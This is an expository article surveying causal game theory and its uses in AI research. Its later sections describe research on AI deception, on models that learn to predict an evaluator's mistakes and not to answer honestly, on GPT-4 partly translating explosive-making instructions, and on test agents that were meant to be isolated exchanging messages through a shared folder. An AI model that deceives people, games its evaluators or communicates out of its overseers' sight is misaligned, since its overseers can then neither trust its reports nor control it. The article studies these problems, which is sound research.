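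Hammond and colleagues published their account of causal games in the peer-reviewed journal *Artificial Intelligence*. *Counterfactual Rationality* first appeared as a technical report. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists a 2026 paper with the same abstract under the title *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*, so some version has probably passed peer review. *Sequential Causal Games* is a preprint from March 2026, so its theorems and experiments are provisional.

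## Where does the graph come from, and which variables are agents?

Every result so far has taken the graph as given, but someone has to decide which variables to include, where the arrows go and which variables are decisions. Much of this can be read from the code of a hiring system, but it is much less obvious for an animal, a market or a large neural network. A wrong graph leads to wrong conclusions about incentives and interventions.

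### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm meets this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. If we looked only at what the rock does, we might mistake it for an agent, since its size is ideal for stopping the water.

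Whether we find an agent depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat works as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, in the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the policy it produces generally doesn't, because the policy no longer learns.

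### From experiments to a labelled graph

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an experimental procedure, which they illustrate with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, and it slips the other way 25% of the time. Its choice and any slip determine its position (X). The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if not. Choosing right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3.

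Suppose we know the three variables but not which of them is a decision. The first algorithm looks for arrows between these variables and their mechanism variables, which stand for the mouse's decision rule (Π_D), the chance of slipping (Θ_X) and the location of the cheese (Θ_U). It takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed, changes one and checks whether the other changes. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the mouse learns to go left, so there is an arrow from Θ_U to Π_D. If the mouse slips 75% of the time, it should also set off to the left, so there is an arrow from Θ_X to Π_D.

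The mouse needs time to notice such changes, so a change to a mechanism has to last for many trials. A change to an ordinary variable affects a single trial, after the mouse's behaviour has settled.

The algorithm then separates what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is "terminal" if it passes two tests:

1. V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything downstream.
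2. V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything downstream.

The arrow from Θ_U to Π_D is terminal because it passes both tests. It passes the first because nothing lies downstream of the payoff, so the test changes nothing. It passes the second because the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location if its choice had no effect on its position. The arrow from Θ_X to Π_D fails the first test, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position had no effect on whether it got the cheese.

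The second algorithm uses these labels to draw the game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here, D is a decision, U is the same agent's utility, and X is a chance variable. A third algorithm converts a game graph into a mechanised graph, using Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance.

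### Assumptions and cases that fool the algorithms

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct game graph if five assumptions hold:

- If we link each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it can affect, each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected cluster, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium after every intervention.
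- An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents, and the agents can respond to the change.

They also assume that the model has exactly one solution after every intervention, which isn't true of many games. The last assumption on the list is realistic for a software simulation but hardly for a market, so for many systems the procedure is more useful as a thought experiment that makes a modeller's assumptions explicit.

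The first assumption fails when two agents share a payoff, such as a robot and the person it helps, whose preferences it doesn't know. The algorithms put all of the robot's and the person's decisions in one cluster and report a single agent.

It also fails when an agent can influence its own payoff only through its reputation. Suppose a tenant decides how carefully to treat a flat, which affects only the landlord's payoff. The landlord can't inspect the flat but knows how the tenant generally behaves, and decides whether to renew the lease, which affects both their payoffs. The graph has no directed path from the tenant's decision to the tenant's payoff, so the algorithms label the tenant's decision and payoff as chance variables.

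Even when the assumptions hold, the labels depend on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an engineer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings** | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| **Thermometer, correct readings** | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| **Blueprint, thermometer** | Blueprint | Thermometer |

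None of these is wrong, but a variable's label is relative to the model and not a fact about the variable alone.

The level of detail can also change what we conclude about an AI system. Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, a critic that estimates the reward from each action and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. If we draw only the critic as an agent, the single-agent tests suggest that the system has no incentive to influence its reward. The algorithms find two agents, so the single-agent tests don't apply. If we draw the whole system as one agent, the tests correctly identify the incentive.

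Mechanised graphs also show when Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a website for predicted clicks can fail. If the predictor learns from past users, the mechanised graph has a path from how users react to posts, through the predictions, to what the website shows. The ordinary graph looks the same however the engineers built the predictor. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the graphical tests for incentives only if no mechanisms except decision rules have incoming arrows.

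### What settled play reveals

In these experiments, we test one agent while holding the other agents' decision rules fixed, so we observe only that agent's best response. Someone who only watches a market sees the result of all agents responding to each other, and several causal structures can produce the same data.

Take the two firms that bottle spring water, where the price is 12 minus the total quantity. Suppose each firm now has a cost per unit that varies from day to day. Both firms know both costs, but the analyst sees only the quantities. A firm with cost c whose rival sells q does best to sell 6 − (c + q)/2, so it sells half a unit less for every extra unit its rival sells. In equilibrium, the first firm sells

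q₁ = (12 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3,

and the second firm's quantity follows the same formula with the costs swapped. If the costs are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the quantities is −0.8. An analyst who fits a line to the data would therefore estimate a response of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

If the costs are normally distributed, more data won't help, because at least three structures fit perfectly:

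| Structure | Effect on firm 2 of forcing firm 1 to sell one more unit |
|---|---|
| **Each firm responds to the other** | Sells 0.5 less |
| **Only firm 2 responds** | Sells 0.8 less |
| **Only firm 1 responds** | No change |

### Solving a model with cycles

We can most easily tell whether a causal model with a cycle has a unique solution when the model is linear. We can then write the variables as v = Bv + u, where B contains the direct effects and u the background variables. The model has a unique solution, v = (I − B)⁻¹u, exactly when the determinant of I − B is not zero. In the water market, this determinant is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the solution is unique.

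If each firm instead sold a full unit less for every extra unit its rival sold, the determinant would be zero. Each firm's equation would then fix the total quantity, so the equations would have no solution if the two totals differed and infinitely many if they were the same. If each firm sold two units less for every extra unit, the equations would have a unique solution, but firms that took turns adjusting would move further away from it. So agents may not reach an equilibrium even when it is unique.

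Halbert White and Karim Chalak argued in 2009 that causal effects are badly defined in a model without a unique solution. Their alternative, called settable systems, gives each variable two roles, as a setting that someone fixes from outside and as a response that its equation determines. If the plug of one of the two manufacturers who want matching plugs is set, the other manufacturer copies its shape. If neither plug is set, both could be round or both could be square, so the modeller needs a further rule to choose between these outcomes.

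Cycles also affect which independences we can infer from the arrows, because d-separation can give wrong answers in a cyclic graph. A stricter test, σ-separation, avoids these errors. Under σ-separation, knowing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path only if the next variable is outside the middle variable's feedback loop.

### Identification from equilibrium data

Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, study what an analyst can learn from a system at equilibrium. Their paper is a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, so its theorems are provisional. They extend a game with hidden inputs, a rule for selecting an equilibrium, and a description of what the analyst can measure. An intervention can change a variable, a payoff, the set of players or the selection rule, and they solve for the equilibrium again after each change. They prove that σ-separation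 never wrongly implies independence if every feedback loop has a unique solution and the graph shows all common causes. It can still miss some independences.

One of their results generalises the problem in the water market. If the hidden inputs are normally distributed and nobody has intervened, the variances and correlations fit a whole family of models, whose causal effects usually differ. There are several ways to narrow the family down:

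- Inputs that are not normally distributed leave extra patterns in the data.
- Knowledge of the game can rule out some structures. If we know that the two firms respond equally strongly, only responses of 0.5 and 2 fit the data, and 2 would make their adjustments grow without limit.
- A targeted experiment can isolate one response. A public tax of 3 per unit on the first firm makes it sell 2 fewer units and its rival 1 more, which shows that the rival's response is 0.5.

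It is much harder if we don't know how our measurements relate to the variables. Suppose we see only x = Hv, where H is an unknown mixture, such as two industry indices that each combine both firms' quantities. Since v = (I − B)⁻¹u, the data depend on H and B only through

M = H(I − B)⁻¹.

For any other matrix of effects B′, the mixture H′ = M(I − B′) gives the same M and therefore the same data. Even B′ = 0, where the firms ignore each other, fits perfectly. Non-normal inputs don't solve this problem, and neither does the tax, because we can't tell how much of the change in each index comes from each firm.

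Dadgostari and Nazemi show that we can still recover the effects by changing how variables respond, one at a time, if the mixture stays the same and we can match measurements across experiments. With d variables, we need to target all d, or d − 1 if the remaining variable directly affects all the others. In a market where ten firms all respond to each other, we would need to target nine. If the ten firms stood in a circle and each responded only to its neighbour on the left, we would need to target all ten. These counts assume we don't know in advance who responds to whom.

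### Hidden intentions in demonstrations

An AI developer may want to use recordings of agents to learn how the world responds to actions. If the agents have a plan that the recordings don't show, the plan is a common cause of their actions. Ghosh's preprint *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate in response to the movement of the car beside it instead of the green light.

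Suppose two robots either both push a door or both wait, according to a hidden plan that says "push" half the time. Only robot A's push opens the door, but the recordings would look the same if only B's did. Ghosh's remedy is to make the demonstrators act at random with some probability σ:

P(action) = (1 − σ) × P(expert's action) + σ × P(random action).

If σ = 0.2 and a random action is equally likely to be a push or a wait, each robot follows the plan 90% of the time. The robots now take different actions in 18% of the recordings, and the door always does what A's action implies.

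We still have to analyse the data correctly. The door opens 82% of the times that B pushes and 18% of the times that B waits, because B's action is evidence about A's. Ghosh proves that the effect of one agent's action aⁱ on the next state s′, given the history h, is

P(s′ | do(aⁱ), h) = Σ P(s′ | aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ, h) × P(a⁻ⁱ | h),

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a⁻ⁱ. This weights A's actions by how often they occur overall, not by how often they accompany B's. The door then opens half the time whatever B does, so B has no effect. The proof assumes that the hidden plan influences the next state only through the agents' actions.

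Ghosh reports that the recovered graph has fewer errors as σ increases, in three coordination tasks with up to four agents. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also made better predictions, but this association disappeared once Ghosh controlled for σ. A model without a graph did equally well on the same data. The graph helped mainly when agents saw only part of the environment or faced a new layout. The demonstrators' random actions mattered most in these tasks, and such randomness is easier to arrange in a simulator than on a road.

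### Must capable agents learn causal models?

A modeler may not need to supply the graph if a capable agent has to learn it anyway. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for an agent that makes one decision in a changing environment. A shift σ in the environment is any local intervention, which changes a variable's value without reference to other variables, or any random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the highest possible.

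According to the theorem, if an agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, we can use its policy alone to recover an approximate causal model of everything upstream of its payoff. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero if δ = 0 and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a policy with low regret.

For example, suppose an agent predicts whether a machine will fail, and gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. We tell it that the air will be humid and that engineers will, with probability r, make a repair that guarantees the machine works. If the agent predicts failure when r is small and switches at r = 0.375, the machine must be equally likely to fail or work at that point, so the probability of failure in humid air without a repair is 0.5/0.625 = 80%. If we instead tell it that the air will be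 dry and it switches at r = 1/6, that probability is 60%. The agent's choices therefore imply that humidity affects failure. If a warning light only reports faults, forcing it on or off wouldn't change the value of r at which the agent switches.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision affects the payoff but not the rest of the environment. This is true of a prediction, but not of most actions.
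- At least some changes in the environment change the best decision.
- The agent does well under all local shifts to all the relevant variables, including ones it can't observe.

It also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but never their average. Richens and Everitt expect that the first assumption can be dropped. They also expect that an agent that copes with fewer shifts would have learned only part of the model.

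Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that take many actions and pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Their environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent doesn't randomise. A goal's depth is the number of steps it requires in sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. We can then estimate the probability P of any transition from one state to another, given an action, with an error of at most

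√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's jumps succeed 70% of the time. It can press a red button and aim for at most k successes in its next 100 jumps, or press a blue button and aim for more than k. A capable robot switches from blue to red as k rises past about 70, so the switching point reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that cares only about the next state need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

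This result requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. If two variables change in the same time step, the agent can pursue any goal without knowing which affects the other. It needs to know the direction only if someone might intervene on them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment and, if δ is below 1/2, to agents that randomise.

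### What the theorems leave open about other agents

Both theorems show that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan or that its designers could easily extract it.

We also learn little about games from them. The 2025 theorem treats other agents as part of the environment and assumes constant transition probabilities, which requires that those agents never adapt. A rock-paper-scissors opponent who learns from past rounds breaks this assumption. We could restore it by including the opponent's memory in the state, but the agent would then have to observe that memory. *MetaMind* (2026), a preprint, similarly argues that existing world models can't support strategic planning because other agents adapt and have their own goals.

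The 2024 theorem covers changes to the environment, but each local shift alters only one mechanism. The theorem therefore applies directly only to post-policy interventions, which leave other agents' decision rules unchanged.

Even when other agents' rules are fixed, an agent can do well by learning how they behave without learning why. Suppose one shopkeeper always charges 5 because that price maximises profit, and another always charges 5 because head office requires it. A customer who knows the price can choose equally well in both shops without knowing the reason for it. The reason would matter if a new tax made a higher price more profitable, because only the first shopkeeper would raise the price. Neither theorem implies that a capable agent has learned this part of the mechanised graph.

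## What have these models shown about AI agents?

AI researchers have used causal games to define terms such as deception, to prove what training can and can't guarantee, and to design learning methods. Mishra and colleagues' list of uses up to 2024 includes designing safe and fair AI systems, studying deception and identifying agents. Most of the work so far consists of definitions, which make vague claims precise, and theorems, which hold for any system that meets their assumptions. We need experiments to learn how particular AI systems behave, and most of the experiments so far involve small games.

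### A definition of deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and colleagues defined deception in structural causal games, which can be used to answer counterfactual questions. They started from a philosophical definition, in which deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief that you don't hold yourself. Because an AI system's beliefs and intentions are hard to observe directly, they defined both in terms of behaviour.

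*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a war game. A signaller's army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows the army's strength and either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees this move, but not the army's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

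In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only armies that retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. It deceives the opponent about the claim "the army is strong" because it meets three conditions:

1. The signaller intentionally causes the opponent's decision. If the opponent were certain to hold back anyway, a weak signaller would rather retreat and get 3, so it defends in order to prevent an attack.
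2. The opponent has a false belief. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. The opponent holds back, as it would from an army it knew to be strong, and it would attack one it knew to be weak.
3. The signaller doesn't believe the claim. (Sahbane and colleagues print "weak" instead of "strong" here, which must be a slip.)

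The signaller meets the third condition in an odd way. It observes whether its army is strong or weak but defends in either case, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about the army's strength.

The opponent's error is also milder than the word "deception" suggests. Its 90% estimate is correct, and it would have held back even if it had seen nothing. The signaller has only withheld the evidence that an honest retreat would have provided. If only 40% of armies were strong, an opponent who saw nothing would attack, and a bluff could prevent that attack. In one equilibrium, two-thirds of weak armies defend, and the opponent attacks half of the armies that defend.

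Ward, Toni and colleagues also experimented with the language models of the time, which had the goal of being judged truthful. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) surveyed other examples from that period using a looser definition, which counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth, whatever the system believes. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), treats deception by language models and AI agents as an empirically demonstrated risk and takes its definition from research on animal signalling. The case that AI systems deceive people therefore doesn't depend on causal games. The causal definition is more useful for specifying what a training method should prevent.

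### Training a signaller not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues compared two such methods. One deletes the arrow from the signaller's move to the opponent's decision during training, so the signaller learns as if it couldn't influence the opponent. The other, called shielding, checks each improved policy against the three conditions and rejects it if it is deceptive in any situation.

In the war game, both methods produced a signaller that defends when strong and retreats when weak. The payoffs above imply that honesty lowers the signaller's average payoff from 2.9 to 2.8 if the opponent's policy is fixed.

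Their second game, retold here, has a tipster who knows which of three horses will win. The tipster usually gains when a gambler backs the winner, but one time in ten it gains more if the gambler backs a particular loser. Deleting the arrow left the tipster with no reason to recommend one horse over another, so it learned nothing. With shielding, it learned to always name the winner, so it still influenced the gambler, but honestly.

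Sahbane and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Shielding needs an honest policy to start from and checks every possible situation, which may be impossible in a larger game. The gambler's policy was also fixed, so the experiments don't show what would happen if it learned too.

### What an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller account of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if, supposing that outcome were guaranteed, some other action would be at least as good for the agent.

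In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth 60 to him and the insurance pays 100, so he gains 40. If he could have the 100 without a fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect the insurance. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still set the fire to gain 40, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

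An agent may also have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough alone. Suppose Alice gives 6 to charity and gets three benefits worth 4 each: she helps people, impresses her friends and pays less tax. Her net gain is 6. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, she would gain only 4 by keeping her money, so she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, she would gain 8 by keeping her money, so she would not give. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would change the agent's decision if they were guaranteed. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she does not intend to, because the newsletter belongs to no such set.

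Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative and Y a set of outcomes. The condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed at the values it has under π].

Y must be as small as possible, and we fix its values only in the situations where they matter. For example, a video website doesn't intend to keep a user watching if the user has fallen asleep with a video playing, because the user would have "watched" whatever the website showed.

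Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, so an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to a utility. But an incentive depends on what optimal policies would gain from controlling the outcome, while an intention depends on why the agent chose its policy.

Researchers can study a system whose goals they don't know by fixing an outcome and checking whether the system changes its behaviour. This test gives the same answers as the definition if the system would act optimally after every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Researchers applied the test to a program trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the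 coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places did adapt.

Researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help instead. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help.

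Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than establish that the user knew how to make the explosive. Such tests on language models generally have this problem, because a sentence that guarantees an outcome usually conveys other information too.

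### A machine that learns what a person wants

In an assistance game, a person and a machine have the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the machine has to infer the person's goal from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

In an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), a paperclip is worth θ dollars to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars. A machine knows only that θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine sees this choice, then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

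As a causal game, this contains the chain

θ → person's choice → machine's choice,

and all three variables have arrows into both agents' payoffs. There is no arrow from θ to the machine's choice, because the machine can't observe θ. The job market had almost the same graph, with the worker's temperament in place of θ. The machine has to know how the person chooses before it can learn anything from what she makes, just as the hiring system had to know which workers would study.

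Suppose the person doesn't know about the machine and maximises the value of her own output. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. The machine should then make 90 of whatever she made, and the total value averages $69. Because her rule is fixed, we can solve for the machine's rule separately.

If she knows that the machine is watching, her decision rule and the machine's are each relevant to the other. In one equilibrium, she makes one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the machine responds by making 50 of each. At θ = 0.5, the total is then $51 instead of $46, and the average over all values of θ rises to about $69.27.

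In another, perverse equilibrium, the person makes two staples to request paperclips and two paperclips to request staples. The average payoff is about $68.28, but neither agent can gain by being the only one to abandon this code. A shared goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the person and the machine will use the best code, and if the machine assumes a different code from the person's, it will make the wrong product.

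### Can training guarantee honest answers?

In an assistance game, we assume the machine already has the right payoff. Real developers have to train a system to have the right goals, and they can reward only what they can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for an AI system that may know things its developers don't. The paper is a June 2026 preprint and contains no experiments.

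They use a causal influence diagram, the single-agent form of a causal game. Let Y be a fact that the developers can't observe, such as whether a program contains a subtle bug. The AI sees a question and some evidence about Y, and gives an answer D. An evaluator forms its own opinion E from the evidence available to it. The payoff U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise, so the graph contains

D → U ← E.

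There is no arrow from Y to U, because developers can't base a reward directly on a fact they can't observe.

An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most likely, which means that for every other value y′,

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes),

where the probabilities come from the AI's own causal model. A referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest decision but not a truthful one. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations settle the answer. This suggests that developers could train an AI to be honest by rewarding true answers.

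But an AI might instead learn to predict what the evaluator will think. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer checks an AI's answers about whether programs are correct, and always catches obvious bugs but misses subtle ones. If 5% of the training programs have subtle bugs, an honest AI that spots them all scores 95%, while an evaluation simulator scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues' first theorem about training shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator.

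If none of the programs in training has a subtle bug, both systems score 100%. They differ only later, when a program does have one and the simulator calls it correct. The second theorem applies to cases like this, where the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes in some other situation. If the training method doesn't favor any of the AIs that do as well as possible in training over the others, it may produce the simulator. The proof compares a payoff for matching the truth with one for matching the evaluator. The same policies are optimal under both payoffs throughout training, so it is impossible to tell from training scores which of the two an AI pursues.

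This result is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that training may produce a simulator, not that it probably will. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either system, so the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. The abstract claims that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty. Such a strategy might still favour honest systems, for example if a neural network learned honest answers more easily than imitation of an evaluator. The theorem doesn't address which is easier to learn. Developers might also avoid indifference by examining a system's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching.

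They make several other simplifying assumptions:

- The AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables.
- The AI is never mistaken about what it observes.
- Every question asks for the value of one variable.
- The evaluator has a correct model of the world, though it may lack information. Friedl and colleagues call this overly optimistic.

The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the AI's answer affect only the AI's payoff, so it does not cover an adviser whose answers change what people do.

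The evaluator is also a chance variable with a fixed rule, so the model has no equilibrium between the evaluator and the AI. A real evaluator who suspected an AI was imitating them might ask it different questions. Friedl and colleagues note that a fuller model would give the evaluator its own beliefs about the world, using the incomplete-information framework of Foxabbott and colleagues.

### Guiding one agent in a team

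*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used MAIDs to design a training method and tested whether guiding a single agent could lead a whole team of AI agents to a better equilibrium.

One of their examples has two logistics companies that share a warehouse. Company A's payoff comes first.

| | B saves space | B works fast |
|---|---|---|
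| **A saves space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A works fast** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

In the two pure equilibria, the companies either both save space or both work fast. Suppose someone makes a pre-policy intervention on one agent by offering A a bonus of 3 for saving space, and B knows this. A then saves space whatever B does, since it gets 12 rather than 6 if B saves space and 6 rather than 5 if B works fast. B's best response is to save space too, so the worse equilibrium, in which both work fast, disappears.

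In the full method, one agent gets a secondary goal in addition to the team's task. A small added network, the pre-policy module, takes in that agent's observations and its progress on the secondary goal, and gives the agent an extra input. If u\* is the desired total payoff and σ_pre is the guidance, the aim is to maximise

P(U = u\* | do(σ_pre)) = Σ_σ P(U = u\* | σ) × P(σ | do(σ_pre)),

where σ ranges over the strategies the team might learn. Liu and colleagues prove that some guidance never lowers this probability, but this is trivial because giving no guidance counts. They also prove that a best form of guidance exists, if the probability meets a continuity condition.

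The researchers chose by hand which agent to guide. They used the relevance graph instead to predict whether agents that learn separately could succeed. They argue that guidance should help these agents most, because the graph has a cycle for an unguided team but not for a guided one.

This argument depends on how one draws the payoffs. In the warehouse game, A's payoff depends on B's choice with or without guidance, so Koller and Milch's test finds a cycle in both cases. B's rule is irrelevant to A only because the bonus is large enough, and the arrows don't show the size of the bonus. The same problem arises in any team whose members choose simultaneously and all receive a payoff that depends on everyone's actions.

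Liu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In a navigation game, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding, and the guided agent also earned a reward for approaching a particular landmark. The other task was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Here the secondary goal was a convention that human players use, such as warning a teammate who holds a valuable five. Each result is an average over five training runs. The table shows how teams with one guided agent compared with three alternatives:

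| Alternative | Team's task | Secondary goal |
|---|---|---|
| **No guidance, and each agent has its own network** | Usually better | Usually better |
| **Secondary reward, but no pre-policy module** | Better | Similar |
| **Guidance for every agent** | Similar | Better |

With guidance, agents that learned separately did about as well on the team's task as agents trained together. The guided teams also outperformed teams trained with two existing methods, LIIR and LAIES, which give every agent extra rewards. That comparison favours the new method, because the LIIR and LAIES teams were given no information about the secondary goal, which in Hanabi reflects human knowledge of good play. Liu and colleagues also left out one of LAIES's two extra rewards, because it requires access to all the agents' actions.

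The benefit had limits in further tests. In several tasks, unguided agents that shared one network did about as well as the guided team. Guidance still helped in Hanabi when the agents' information was noisy during both training and testing, but it gave no clear advantage when the noise appeared only in testing. In a navigation team with one fast agent and two slower ones, guiding a slower agent worked slightly better than guiding the fast one, perhaps because the slower two found it hardest to coordinate with each other.

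These results are evidence that guiding one agent can help a team, but they are weaker evidence that the causal graph is useful. The comparisons vary the added module, the rewards and the number of guided agents, but they don't test whether the MAID analysis contributed to the improvement, since someone could have designed the same module and rewards without drawing a graph.

The agents were also small networks, each trained for one game. Liu and colleagues left language models to future work, and Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 without giving it a causal graph. So neither study tests whether a language-model agent plays better, or predicts other agents better, when it has one.

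### When a missing arrow is wrong

The conclusions of each of these models depend on the arrows it leaves out. For example, deleting the arrow from a signaller's move to its opponent's decision removes the incentive to deceive only if the signaller can't influence the opponent in any other way. Modellers may leave out an arrow between two AI agents because the designers meant to keep them apart, but the agents may still find a way to communicate.

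Suppose a company tests several AI agents at once and intends to isolate them, but they exchange messages through a shared folder. A graph based on the intended isolation would have no arrows between the agents and would wrongly imply that one agent's actions can't affect another's.
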